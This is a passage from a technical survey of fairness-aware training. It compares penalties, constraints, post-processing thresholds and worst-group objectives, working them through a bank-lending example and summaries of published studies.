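(1/t) × ln[(1/n) × (exp(t × loss₁) + … + exp(t × lossₙ))].

When t is positive, the exponential magnifies large losses, and the logarithm returns the result to the scale of a loss. Li (2021), in *Tilted empirical risk minimization*, explains that the objective approaches the ordinary average when t is near zero, the largest loss when t is very large, and the smallest loss when t is very negative. Each example's influence on the gradient is proportional to exp(t × loss).

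The bank again has to tilt at the level of groups, because tilting individual 0/1 losses leaves the ranking unchanged. If it weights each group's term by the group's share of applicants, the two models score as follows:

| t | Model 1 | Model 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.0480 | 0.0530 | Model 1 |
| 1 | 0.0518 | 0.0530 | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.0562 | 0.0531 | Model 2 |
| 10 | 0.1134 | 0.0534 | Model 2 |
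| towards infinity | 0.3000 | 0.0800 | Model 2 |

The chosen model changes at about t = 1.3. At t = 2, an applicant from the smaller group counts 1.75 times as much as one from the larger group under model 1, but only 1.06 times as much under model 2, because the extra weight shrinks as the gap closes. The group shares also affect the choice. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) analyses a version that weights all groups equally, under which model 2 would be chosen at every positive t.

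A negative t is useful when large losses come from bad data. Li describes a test on CIFAR10, a standard set of small labelled images, in which 20 simulated annotators always gave the right label and 80 labelled at random. Tilting by annotator with a negative t did as well as a method given the identities of the reliable annotators, and its accuracy was 5% higher than that of earlier methods designed for the problem. In another test, Li used a positive t to compress data about two groups of people. A large t made the two groups' errors almost identical, and moderate values gave compromises between that result and the result without tilting.

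A large loss can indicate either a mislabelled record or a person whom the model serves badly, and a single tilt magnifies or suppresses both, depending on whether t is positive or negative. Li addresses this by tilting at two levels, with a negative t within each group and a positive t across groups. On one medical data set with noisy labels and unequal classes, this did better than methods built for either problem alone. The proofs cover only generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. Training takes at most about twice as long as with the ordinary average.

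### The case against fixed weights

Like λ, the number t has no meaning that a regulator or customer could check. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a similar complaint about penalties in *Position*, which they have since revised. They argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, engineers should start from a constraint rather than default to a weighted sum with fixed weights.

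Part of their argument is mathematical. In a convex problem, roughly one whose loss surface is a single bowl, some fixed weight gives the same answer as the constraint, and that weight equals the Lagrange multiplier. Neural networks rarely offer convex problems. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple problem in which no fixed weight works:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2.

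Since cos x falls as x grows, the solution is the largest permitted x. For ε = 0.5 this is about 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c × sin x. This curve bends downwards over the whole range, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which meets the constraint but makes cos x as large as possible. Even setting c to the correct multiplier, 0.58, gives π/2. The Lagrangian method found the right answer at every level of ε tested, but only with damped updates; without damping, it oscillated or stopped at one end.

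The bank could face the same problem. Suppose its class also contained a model 3 with error rates of 4.2% and 14.2%, for an average of 5.2% and a gap of 10 points. The constraint would select model 3, which has a lower average error than model 2, but no value of λ would select it. At λ = 0.02, models 1 and 2 both score 0.0536 and model 3 scores 0.0540. Model 1 has the lowest score when λ is smaller, and model 2 has the lowest when λ is larger.

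Penalising only the excess over a stated level solves both problems. If the bank penalises only the part of the gap above 10 points, every λ greater than about 0.022 selects model 3. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, a weight above 1.73 on the excess puts the lowest point at the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such classical penalty methods from their criticism, which concerns penalties on the whole quantity. Súkeník and Lampert describe another remedy, minimising the largest weighted term instead of the sum. If the bank divides the average error by 0.052 and the gap by 0.10, the larger result is 1 for model 3, 1.02 for model 2 and 2.8 for model 1. Much of the mathematical objection is therefore to adding the terms without stating a level, and an engineer can state a level without using multipliers.

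Another part of the argument concerns cost. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its connection weights to be active, within one percentage point. They began with two penalty weights that gave results on either side of the target, then repeatedly tried a value between the closest two (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale):

| Run | Penalty weight | Share of connection weights active |
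|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Earlier work on the same task had met the target in a single run by using a constraint. Seven attempts at about eight minutes each are a minor inconvenience, but they would be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that removing too many connections can hurt performance, but this experiment does not show that, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run.

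Another experiment compared the methods on 400 points, half from each of two classes, with a rule that the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. The researchers tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. No penalty weight gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to between 75% and 99.5%. The closest, at 75%, had an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The researchers concede that a finer search might find a suitable penalty weight between 1 and 2.15, and the multiplier settled within that range, at 1.83. The count of 15 against 0 also exaggerates the contrast, because a step size and a penalty weight are different kinds of quantity. The experiment does support the narrower claim that training often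 tolerates a badly chosen step size, whereas a badly chosen penalty weight changes which problem it solves. The multiplier updates added 5% to the training time on this task and 2% on the digits.

The rest of the argument is about accountability. A stated level is a claim about the model that outsiders can check and contest. If the bank raises its limit from 10 points to 15, it visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering λ from 0.03 to 0.01 also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning. The bank might then report only the model's accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues accept that anyone can still measure the gap of a penalised model, but argue that there is no stated level to compare it with. Yet a bank could publish a limit separately, train with a penalty and test the finished model against the limit. The accountability would then come from the published limit and the test, whatever the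 training method.

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections to using constraints instead of penalties. Some quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, and they agree that a penalty may suit these better. Penalties also work with existing training methods and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable compromise is not enough when compliance is compulsory, and that multipliers preserve most of the usual training process. Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, because small random batches give noisy estimates of the violation, the multipliers may oscillate or diverge, and damping adds settings to tune. They regard this as a reason to improve the methods, since penalties are subject to the same noise and shift the difficulty to choosing λ. Finally, they acknowledge that a model may meet a constraint in training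 and violate it on new data, but note that penalties are no safer in this respect.

The choice between a penalty and a constraint can matter little when the true multipliers are small, because the penalised solution can then be close to the constrained one, according to *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026). A small multiplier means that tightening the requirement slightly would reduce accuracy only a little.

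Ramirez and colleagues advise engineers to decide first whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement. If it is a requirement, they suggest looking for a way to satisfy it by construction, such as an output layer that can produce only permitted values. If there is none, engineers can use precise but computationally intensive solvers for smaller problems and the Lagrangian method for large neural networks, adding damping if the plain updates oscillate.

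### Does a requirement met in training hold on new data?

The usual guarantees of learning theory cover the objective as a whole. As Chamon and Ribeiro point out, a guarantee for a penalised objective does not establish whether the model meets the requirement. Suppose the bank knows only that the sum R̂(h) + 0.02 × gap is within 0.01 of its true value. The measured gap could then be wrong by as much as 50 percentage points. The bank can do better by bounding each quantity separately. Súkeník and Lampert show that such bounds hold simultaneously with only a small loss of confidence.

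Chamon and Ribeiro extend the theory to constraints. They count a class as learnable under constraints if, with enough data, training almost certainly produces a model whose loss is close to the best attainable and which meets every average constraint to within a small tolerance. They prove that, for bounded losses, this is possible exactly when ordinary learning is. The number of examples needed is proportional to

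(d + ln(1/δ)) / τ²,

where d is the VC dimension, δ the permitted probability of failure and τ the tolerance. This matches the usual formula for learning without constraints, so halving the tolerance takes four times as much data in either case.

The theorem requires this number of examples from each distribution to which a constraint applies, so the bank needs enough applicants from the smaller group. If a fixed model has a true error rate of 8% in that group, a sample of 1,000 members gives an estimate within about 1.7 percentage points of the true rate, and a sample of 100 gives one within about 5. A bank that must keep the gap below 10 points should therefore train to a stricter limit, especially if the group is small.

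This theorem assumes that training finds the best model that meets the constraints on the sample, which is rarely practical with neural networks. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a further result for the Lagrangian approach. This result requires convex losses and a sufficiently rich model class, and training must nearly minimise the Lagrangian before each update of the multipliers. In practice engineers alternate quickly between updating the model and updating the multipliers, as Chamon and Ribeiro did in their experiments, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the analysis to non-convex losses, and *AL-CoLe* (2025) gives a guarantee for the augmented Lagrangian that covers both the loss and the constraint violation on new data.

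In one experiment, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without constraints, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of predictions on the test set. With a constraint on every training example, more than 99% of test predictions were insensitive to gender. They acknowledge that hiding gender from the model would have been a simpler way to achieve this in such an easy case. People who were non-white, born outside the United States or married were overrepresented among the fifth whose constraints had the largest multipliers, which suggests that other features carried information about gender.

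A model can also overfit to its constraints. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, warn engineers to expect a model that just meets a constraint in training to violate it slightly on new data. They propose adjusting the model's weights on one set of examples and the multipliers on another. A network may have millions of weights but only a handful of multipliers, so adjusting the multipliers is much less likely to overfit the second set. For this method, they prove a bound, independent of the model's size, on the difference between the violation on the second set and on new data. For one constraint whose loss ranges from 0 to 1, with 5,000 examples in the second set, the bound is about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The proof applies to a random draw from a sequence of models and relies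 on an idealised training procedure.

Cotter and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the guarantee. They generated 1,000 points from two overlapping clusters, split them equally into training, validation and test sets, and required classifiers to detect at least 97% of one class. Over ten random splits, using one set to fit the model and another to enforce the requirement brought the classifiers consistently closer to meeting it on test data than using the combined set for both. The largest networks benefited most. Accuracy was slightly lower with separate sets, since fewer examples remained for fitting the model.

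Engineers often train a model for each of many penalty weights and plot the results to find the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Súkeník and Lampert prove that, given enough examples, every model on the true frontier, which reflects expected performance on new data, has a close counterpart on the frontier calculated from training data. But the calculated frontier can also include models that are far from the true one. In their counterexample, the labels are coin tosses, and the two aims are to make few errors and to keep the rule simple. Every rule is wrong half the time on new data, so only the simplest rules belong on the true frontier. More complicated rules fit more of the noise in the training data, so they appear to gain accuracy in exchange for simplicity. Súkeník and Lampert advise evaluating the candidate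 models again, for instance on validation data, before choosing among them.

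## What does a fairness term do, and is training the right place for it?

To penalise or limit unfairness, engineers need a formula that measures it. Most such formulas compare a model's decisions or errors across groups, such as people of different races. Three comparisons dominate the literature, and in most realistic cases a model cannot make groups equal on all three. A term that enforces equality on one may therefore widen the gap on another.

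### Three definitions and why they conflict

Suppose the bank's model gives every applicant either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying, and the bank approves everyone with the higher score. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It includes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank would not learn.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
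| Approved, and repay | 720 | 360 |
| Approved, but default | 80 | 40 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 | 240 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 120 | 360 |

- *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive decisions. The model violates it, because the bank approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B.
- *Equalised odds* requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves, which is 90% in group A (720 of 800) and 60% in group B (360 of 600). The false-positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves, which is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. The model violates this definition too.
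- *Group calibration* requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. The model satisfies it. Of the applicants who score 90%, 90% repay in both groups, and of those who score 40%, 40% would.

A fairness term usually measures the absolute gap between two such rates. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) uses the gap in approval rates for demographic parity, and the gap in true-positive rates alone for *equal opportunity*, a looser version of equalised odds.

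The conflict between calibration and equalised odds became public in a dispute over a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018), journalists at ProPublica pointed out that the score's false-positive rates differed between Black and White defendants. The organisation that produced the scores replied that the difference followed from the scores being calibrated by race. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) then independently proved that no model can satisfy both definitions exactly unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome being predicted).

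The reason is a matter of arithmetic. In group A, 800 people repay and 200 default, so the odds of repaying are 4. In group B they are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Among the people whom the bank approves,

odds of repaying = odds in the whole group × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

This gives 4 × 0.9/0.4 = 9 for group A and 1.5 × 0.6/0.1 = 9 for group B. Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups only because group B's higher ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate offsets its lower starting odds. If both groups had group B's rates of 60% and 10%, the odds among approved applicants would be 24 in group A and 9 in group B, so 96% would repay in group A and 90% in group B. A similar equation holds for refused applicants, with the factor (1 − true-positive rate)/(1 − false-positive rate). When both groups have the same rates, different starting odds can lead to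 the same results only if the factor is infinite for approved applicants and zero for refused ones, which requires a model that makes no errors.

These proofs assume that people's behaviour is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that the conflict can disappear if a decision-maker changes the stakes of the decision. A lender would do this by changing what approval or refusal is worth to applicants, so that repayment rates change.

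### What ordinary training already provides

ERM tends to produce calibrated scores without any fairness term. To measure how far a model falls short, Liu and colleagues define the *calibration gap*. This is the average difference between a person's score and the actual rate of the outcome among people in her group who have that score. They prove that, for the squared loss,

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess risk),

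where the excess risk is the model's risk minus that of the best possible score that uses both the features and the group.

Suppose that a model gives some people in one group a score of 80%, but only 70% of them repay. Changing their score to 70% would lower their average squared loss by 0.10², or 0.01. A model whose risk is close to the minimum has few such improvements left, so its scores must be nearly calibrated. With an excess risk of 0.0001, the average gap between score and repayment rate is at most 4 percentage points. The bound for a single group also depends on the group's size, and at the same excess risk it is about 2 points for a group that makes up 90% of applicants and about 6 points for one that makes up 10%.

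Lowering the risk has the opposite effect on the other two definitions. Calibrated scores must average 80% in group A and 60% in group B, because those are the repayment rates. Equal averages would require inaccurate scores in at least one group. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between groups' average scores is at least a fixed amount, which depends on how much the base rates differ, minus a multiple of √(excess risk). They prove a similar bound on the gap among people with the same actual outcome, where the fixed amount also depends on how unpredictable the outcome is. As training reduces the excess risk, both lower bounds rise.

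The team tested these results on census data and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ERM gave nearly calibrated scores for many groups, including some defined by arbitrary combinations of features, even when the model did not use the group as an input. The guarantee is weaker if the model class is too rigid, or if group membership matters for the prediction but the features contain little information about the group.

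Calibration is also a modest standard. A bank that scored everyone in group A at 80% and everyone in group B at 60% would be calibrated if those were the groups' actual repayment rates, even though it ignored every difference between individuals. Calibration doesn't correct a bad label either, such as health costs used as a stand-in for patients' needs. Liu and colleagues conclude that people should accept calibration as their fairness criterion only if they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in that application.

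### Two ways to train for parity

If the bank wants demographic parity or equalised odds, it has to depart from plain ERM at some stage. One option is a constraint that Zafar and colleagues (2017) designed for linear models. Such a model approves an applicant if her weighted sum, d(x) = w·x + b, is positive. The larger d(x) is in either direction, the further the applicant is from the boundary between approval and refusal. The method has four steps:

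1. Set z = 1 for applicants in group A and z = 0 for those in group B, and let z̄ be the average of z.
2. Write down the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary, (1/n) × [(z₁ − z̄)d(x₁) + … + (zₙ − z̄)d(xₙ)].
3. Find the weights that minimise the usual loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c.
4. If the approval rates still differ too much, lower c and train again.

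When the groups are equally large, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average values of d(x). The covariance is linear in the weights, so a convex problem such as logistic regression stays convex, and standard solvers can find the best solution. The model needs applicants' group labels only during training.

The method can fail because equal average distances do not imply equal approval rates. Suppose half of group A has d(x) = 1 and half has d(x) = −1, while a tenth of group B has d(x) = 9 and the rest has d(x) = −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero too, but the bank approves 50% of group A and 10% of group B.

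Agarwal and colleagues (2018) instead turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses their method as a baseline for equalised odds. It is simplest to follow for demographic parity. Let μ be a Lagrange multiplier on the amount by which group A's approval rate exceeds group B's. With 1,000 applicants in each group, approving one more person in group A then has the same effect on the objective as 2μ extra errors, and approving one more in group B offsets 2μ errors. At μ = 0.1, this is equivalent to giving the training examples these weights:

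| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Defaulted | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The algorithm trains any standard model on the weighted examples, measures the gap in approval rates, adjusts the multipliers and repeats. The adjustment, known as *exponentiated gradient*, scales the multipliers by a factor instead of adding to them. The final classifier is a random mixture of the trained models.

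With the weights in the table, the best model approves an applicant in group A if her chance of repaying is above 60%, and one in group B if it is above 40%. Once μ rises slightly above 0.1, the model therefore approves everyone in group B, including those who score 40%. If the bank uses this model for two-thirds of its decisions and the original model for the rest, both groups have an approval rate of 80%. Errors among the 2,000 applicants rise from 440 (22%) to 520 (26%), an example of the *fairness-accuracy trade-off*. Of the 400 additional people the bank approves in group B, 160 repay and 240 default.

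### Setting the thresholds after training

In this example, repeated training only gives the two groups different approval thresholds, which the bank could have set directly on the original scores. Setting them directly is *post-processing*, and Hardt, Price and Srebro developed a version for equalised odds in 2016.

Exact equality may require random decisions. In the original table, the true-positive and false-positive rates each differ by 30 points between the groups. To bring both differences within 20 points, the bank can approve a random quarter of the group B applicants who score 40%. This admits 60 more good borrowers and 90 more defaulters, a net increase of 30 errors. If the rates must be exactly equal and only two scores are available, the rule with the fewest errors is to approve everybody, which makes 600 errors instead of 440.

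The accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how much its error rates are allowed to differ between groups, so it is misleading to compare a post-processed model with exactly equal error rates to a trained model with only roughly equal ones. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify this as a common mistake in earlier studies. Another mistake was to apply the competing methods to underlying models of different quality, so that a new method could seem better only because it started from more accurate scores.

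Their remedy for the second problem is *unprocessing*. They take a model trained for fairness and reset each group's threshold to maximise accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness requirement. They can then post-process those scores to meet any chosen limit on the difference between groups, so that they compare methods at the same level of fairness.

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of methods. Four were learners without a fairness method: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees together. The other 16 paired one of these learners with one of five fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient and two methods that alter the data before training. They trained 50 versions of each combination with different settings, or 1,000 models per experiment. Five data sets, with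 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, came from the American Community Survey and covered outcomes such as income and employment. A sixth contained medical expenditure records. Some experiments compared four racial groups and others two, which brought the total to 11 experiments and 11,000 models.

For each experiment, the researchers unprocessed every model and chose the most accurate one on validation data. They post-processed that model to many levels of equalised odds, then compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. In every experiment, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Exponentiated gradient was among the best of the other methods but took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

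This is strong evidence that a lender with accurate scores can choose its position on the trade-off by setting thresholds, but weaker evidence for leaving the training objective alone. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest the fairness methods may have benefited from their much greater computing time, and cite work in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels or cope with distribution shift. An engineer might therefore include fairness-trained models among the candidates and choose the final thresholds afterwards.

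Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text, and on tabular data gradient boosting probably comes close to the best possible scores. Hardt and his co-authors proved in 2016 that post-processing such scores is close to optimal under squared loss. Woodworth and colleagues (2017) constructed examples with other losses and models in which it is not close to optimal. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data. They also had to leave out the many published methods that lack usable software.

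### Later evidence on where to intervene

Wilms and Heitz (2026) give a more general proof in *Fairness vs Performance*. They consider every possible decision rule, however the engineer produces it. They show that the rules on the Pareto frontier between the decision-maker's benefit and a single measure of group fairness always apply a threshold for each group to people's true probabilities. For demographic parity, suppose a rule refuses someone with a 70% chance of repaying and approves someone in the same group with a 50% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's approval rate unchanged and lowers expected defaults. Only a rule that approves everyone above some threshold leaves no such swaps. The theorem doesn't cover equalised odds, which involves two rates, and real lenders have only estimates of the true probabilities.

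Wilms and Heitz also examined a method that trains a model for both accuracy and equal approval rates. On census data, setting thresholds on a logistic regression gave a better trade-off between the two, partly because the trained method was less accurate even without a fairness requirement. The trained model reduced the gap in approval rates by effectively applying a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other. It had no access to group membership but inferred it from the other features. Wilms and Heitz call this anecdotal but expect the same of other methods that seek the best trade-off.

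Their result complicates an important objection to post-processing, that the bank usually needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. The bank may not have this information, and using it may be illegal. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) reports that some jurisdictions forbid using different classification methods for different groups in tasks such as hiring. A model trained with a fairness term can comply with a ban on using group membership directly, yet treat the groups much as explicit thresholds would. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should then regard such a model as discriminatory too.

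Some post-processing methods work without group membership. *CAFP* (2026) runs the trained model on each person twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. This removes the attribute's direct influence but leaves features correlated with it unchanged, so error rates may still differ between groups. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) provides post-processing algorithms both for when the group is known and for when it is not. Finding the right adjustment is typically easier when the group is known, because unfairness then falls steadily as the adjustment grows.

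Other studies disagree about the value of changing training to improve fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates the common view that such methods typically reach the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because they optimise both together. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits existing methods of this kind into two steps, one that considers only performance and one that adjusts the predictions for fairness after training. In its experiments, the two-step versions matched the originals almost exactly. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that post-processing can achieve the best possible worst-case performance when predicting quantities under demographic parity, and advises practitioners to concentrate on improving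 the ordinary model.

Correcting for fairness both during and after training gives mixed results. *FairML* (2024) reports that a fairness constraint in training followed by post-processing did better than post-processing alone, in tests on models that allow for clusters in the data. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) found that, on two tabular data sets, the combination generally did better than one method alone and worse than the other.

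Post-processing can also fail in practice. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used threshold-setting tool to models from eight evaluations in fields such as lending, health care and education. When the original gap in positive decisions was above 20 percentage points, the tool reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 5 points, it increased disparity in 3 of 4. All five failures in the high-disparity cases reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on data not used to train the model. The tool also made some decisions at random, so identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed. The cases are few, and two of the eight evaluations share a data source, but the results suggest that a bank should fit thresholds on separate data and leave a nearly equal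 model alone.

Applying a fairness correction at a different stage does not compensate for badly corrupted data. Konstantinov and Lampert analyse an adversary who can replace a random fraction of the training records with anything. They prove that this adversary can prevent every learning method, including post-processing, from reliably approaching the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable excess unfairness is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population, so it is about five times as large for a group of 10% as for one of 50%. In some cases the adversary can increase unfairness while leaving accuracy at its maximum, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice. This is a worst case, and ordinary recording errors may do less damage.

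### When a smaller gap makes people worse off

A term that penalises the gap between groups can fall because one group does better or because the other does worse. *Levelling down* means reducing a gap by harming the better-off group without helping anyone else. Dwork and colleagues show when an objective rewards it. Let l₁ and l₂ be the error rates of two groups, and let λ, between 0 and 1, set the importance of equality in

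(1 − λ)(l₁ + l₂) + λ|l₁ − l₂|.

If group 1 has the higher error rate, then |l₁ − l₂| is l₁ − l₂, and the objective simplifies to

l₁ + (1 − 2λ)l₂.

When λ is below 1/2, lowering either error rate improves the objective. At exactly 1/2, only the worse-off group's error rate counts. Above 1/2, the coefficient of l₂ is negative, so training can improve the objective by making more errors in the better-off group.

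The bank's model 2 had error rates of 8% in the smaller group and 5% in the larger. Suppose the model class also contained a model 4 with an error rate of 8% in both. Model 4 lowers neither group's error rate, but at λ = 0.6 it scores 0.064 and model 2 scores 0.070, so training selects model 4. At λ = 0.4, model 4 scores 0.096 and model 2 scores 0.090, so training selects model 2.

If the loss weights groups by their size, as the ordinary average does, the tipping point becomes the better-off group's share of the population, and a penalty of λ times the gap rewards levelling down once λ exceeds that share. For the bank's larger group the tipping point is 0.9, but it would be 0.1 if the better-off group made up only 10% of applicants. A constraint can also lead to levelling down. If the bank allowed a gap of at most 2 points, it would have to reject model 2 and could accept model 4.

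Dwork and colleagues distinguish a good measure of unfairness from a good objective. They imagine a teacher designing a one-semester course to close a gap between two groups of students. If no such course could raise the weaker group to the stronger group's level, an objective with λ above 1/2 would favour teaching the stronger group badly. The gap in performance may still be a useful measure of unfairness whose causes began long before the course. They accept that equality can justify such losses, for instance when people would rather hold a lottery than permit any inequity.

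Levelling down can also happen when fairness is enforced after training. Cruz and Hardt note that enforcing equalised odds exactly can make decisions for all but one group less accurate than the scores allow, with some decisions made at random. Allowing a small difference in error rates between groups reduces this harm.

Wilms and Heitz give a starker example, in which fairness means equal average benefit from a decision. A treatment helps people who have a disease and harms those who do not, and the decision-maker wants to treat the sick but tolerates some unnecessary treatment. In their synthetic population, the rule that reached near-equality with the least loss to the decision-maker treated the members of one group who were *least* likely to be sick and refused those most likely to be. This brought the group's average benefit down close to the other group's. An engineer could notice such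 a rule when setting thresholds by hand, but might miss it in a complicated model.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that much fairness research treats equality as the goal by default and accepts levelling down as a way to reach it. They would set minimum acceptable standards and improve results for the groups that fall short. Their objection applies to penalties on gaps between groups, not to all fairness terms. Making results worse for the better-off group does not help a model meet a limit on each group's error rate or reduce the worst group's loss.

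Sometimes both groups can gain. Dwork and colleagues describe a feature that predicts opposite outcomes in two groups. A single linear rule that is perfect for the majority is then wrong about everyone in the minority, but separate rules can be perfect for both. They propose training a separate classifier for each group and, when a group is small, adding other groups' data at a reduced weight. On 47 data sets, with an arbitrary feature treated as the sensitive one, their method improved performance on many and worsened it on far fewer. As with separate thresholds, a bank could use this method only where the law allows it to use group membership.

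### Should the rates be equal at all?

Some researchers dispute that equal rates are a legitimate aim. Cruz and Hardt cite Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) as rejecting equal error rates altogether. The bank's original table supports this position. The bank applied one standard to everybody, approving people with a 90% chance of repaying and refusing those with a 40% chance. Error rates differed only because more people in group B had the lower score. Once the bank equalises approval rates, it refuses an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying if they are in group A, but will probably approve them if they are in group B. The change can also hurt the people it is meant to help, since 240 of the 400 additional borrowers default.

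Defenders of parity reply that the data may be unfair. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, imagine a world in which attributes such as race and gender have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through features such as debt. Base rates in that world are equal across groups, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies. Models trained on data from this world can satisfy all three definitions, and enforcing parity on a model trained on real data can make it more accurate when judged by the fairer world's outcomes. On this view, the 80 extra errors in the bank's example are disagreements with biased records and may not be real errors.

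Leininger and colleagues alter the data before training to resemble a fairer world. This removed most of the conflict between fairness and accuracy in a simulation, where they knew the unbiased outcomes, and on American mortgage records. But nobody can observe the fairer world in real data. The method depends on a correct account of what causes what, and on the moral judgement that differences caused by group membership should not count.

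Whether this defence succeeds for the bank depends on why the base rates differ. If earlier lenders recorded late payments by group B as defaults and overlooked them in group A, the labels are wrong, and correcting them makes predictions both fairer and more accurate. If employment discrimination lowered group B's incomes, the higher default rate is unjust but real, and borrowers who take on loans they can't repay will still suffer. Demographic parity is easier to defend where a positive decision benefits people whatever their label, as a place on a free training course might.

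Cruz and Hardt mention an intermediate view, which treats unequal error rates as a diagnostic and not as something to adjust directly. In the bank's table, the model misclassifies 240 of the 600 good borrowers in group B but only 80 of the 800 in group A. Changing the threshold can change how many of these people receive loans, but to identify them the bank needs better information about the applicants in group B, such as their record of paying rent.

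## Does minimising the worst group's loss protect groups that the average neglects?

A term that penalises the gap between two groups can improve because the better-off group does worse. An engineer can avoid this by dropping the comparison and minimising the *worst-group loss*, the average loss of the group for which the model does worst:

minimise the largest of R₁(h), …, R_K(h),

where R_k(h) is the average loss of model h in group k. The bank's model 1 has error rates of 2% and 30%, so its worst-group loss is 30%. Model 2, with 5% and 8%, has a worst-group loss of 8%, and the bank selects it however few applicants the smaller group contains.

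Minimising the worst group's loss also limits the damage from one kind of distribution shift. If the mix of applicants changes but each group behaves as before, the new error rate is a weighted average of the two groups' error rates, so it can't exceed the larger one. Model 2 therefore errs on at most 8% of applicants under any mix, while model 1 could err on up to 30%. Minimising worst-group loss is a case of *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises the largest expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. Here the set contains every mixture of the two groups, but the limit doesn't apply to a group that is missing from the data.

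### How repeated training can drive a minority away

Many services retrain their models on data from their current users, and badly served users tend to leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this process in rounds. In each round, a group gains some new users and keeps a share of its existing ones, and that share falls as the group's loss rises.

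Suppose a speech recogniser can use either of two models with the same error rates as the bank's. Each user leaves with a probability equal to her group's error rate, and 100 people from each group join in every round. A group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, at 100 divided by its error rate:

| Model in use | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
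| Model 1 | 5,000 | 333 | 6% |
| Model 2 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 38% |

As before, ERM selects model 1 whenever the smaller group makes up less than 12% of the data. If the service starts with 10,000 users, 1,000 of them from the smaller group, ERM selects model 1. The smaller group then shrinks, and ERM selects model 1 again in every later round of training. If the service instead starts with 2,000 users from the smaller group, ERM selects model 2 and the group's share rises towards 38%. Both groups gain new users at the same rate in either case, so the outcomes differ only because of the initial mix.

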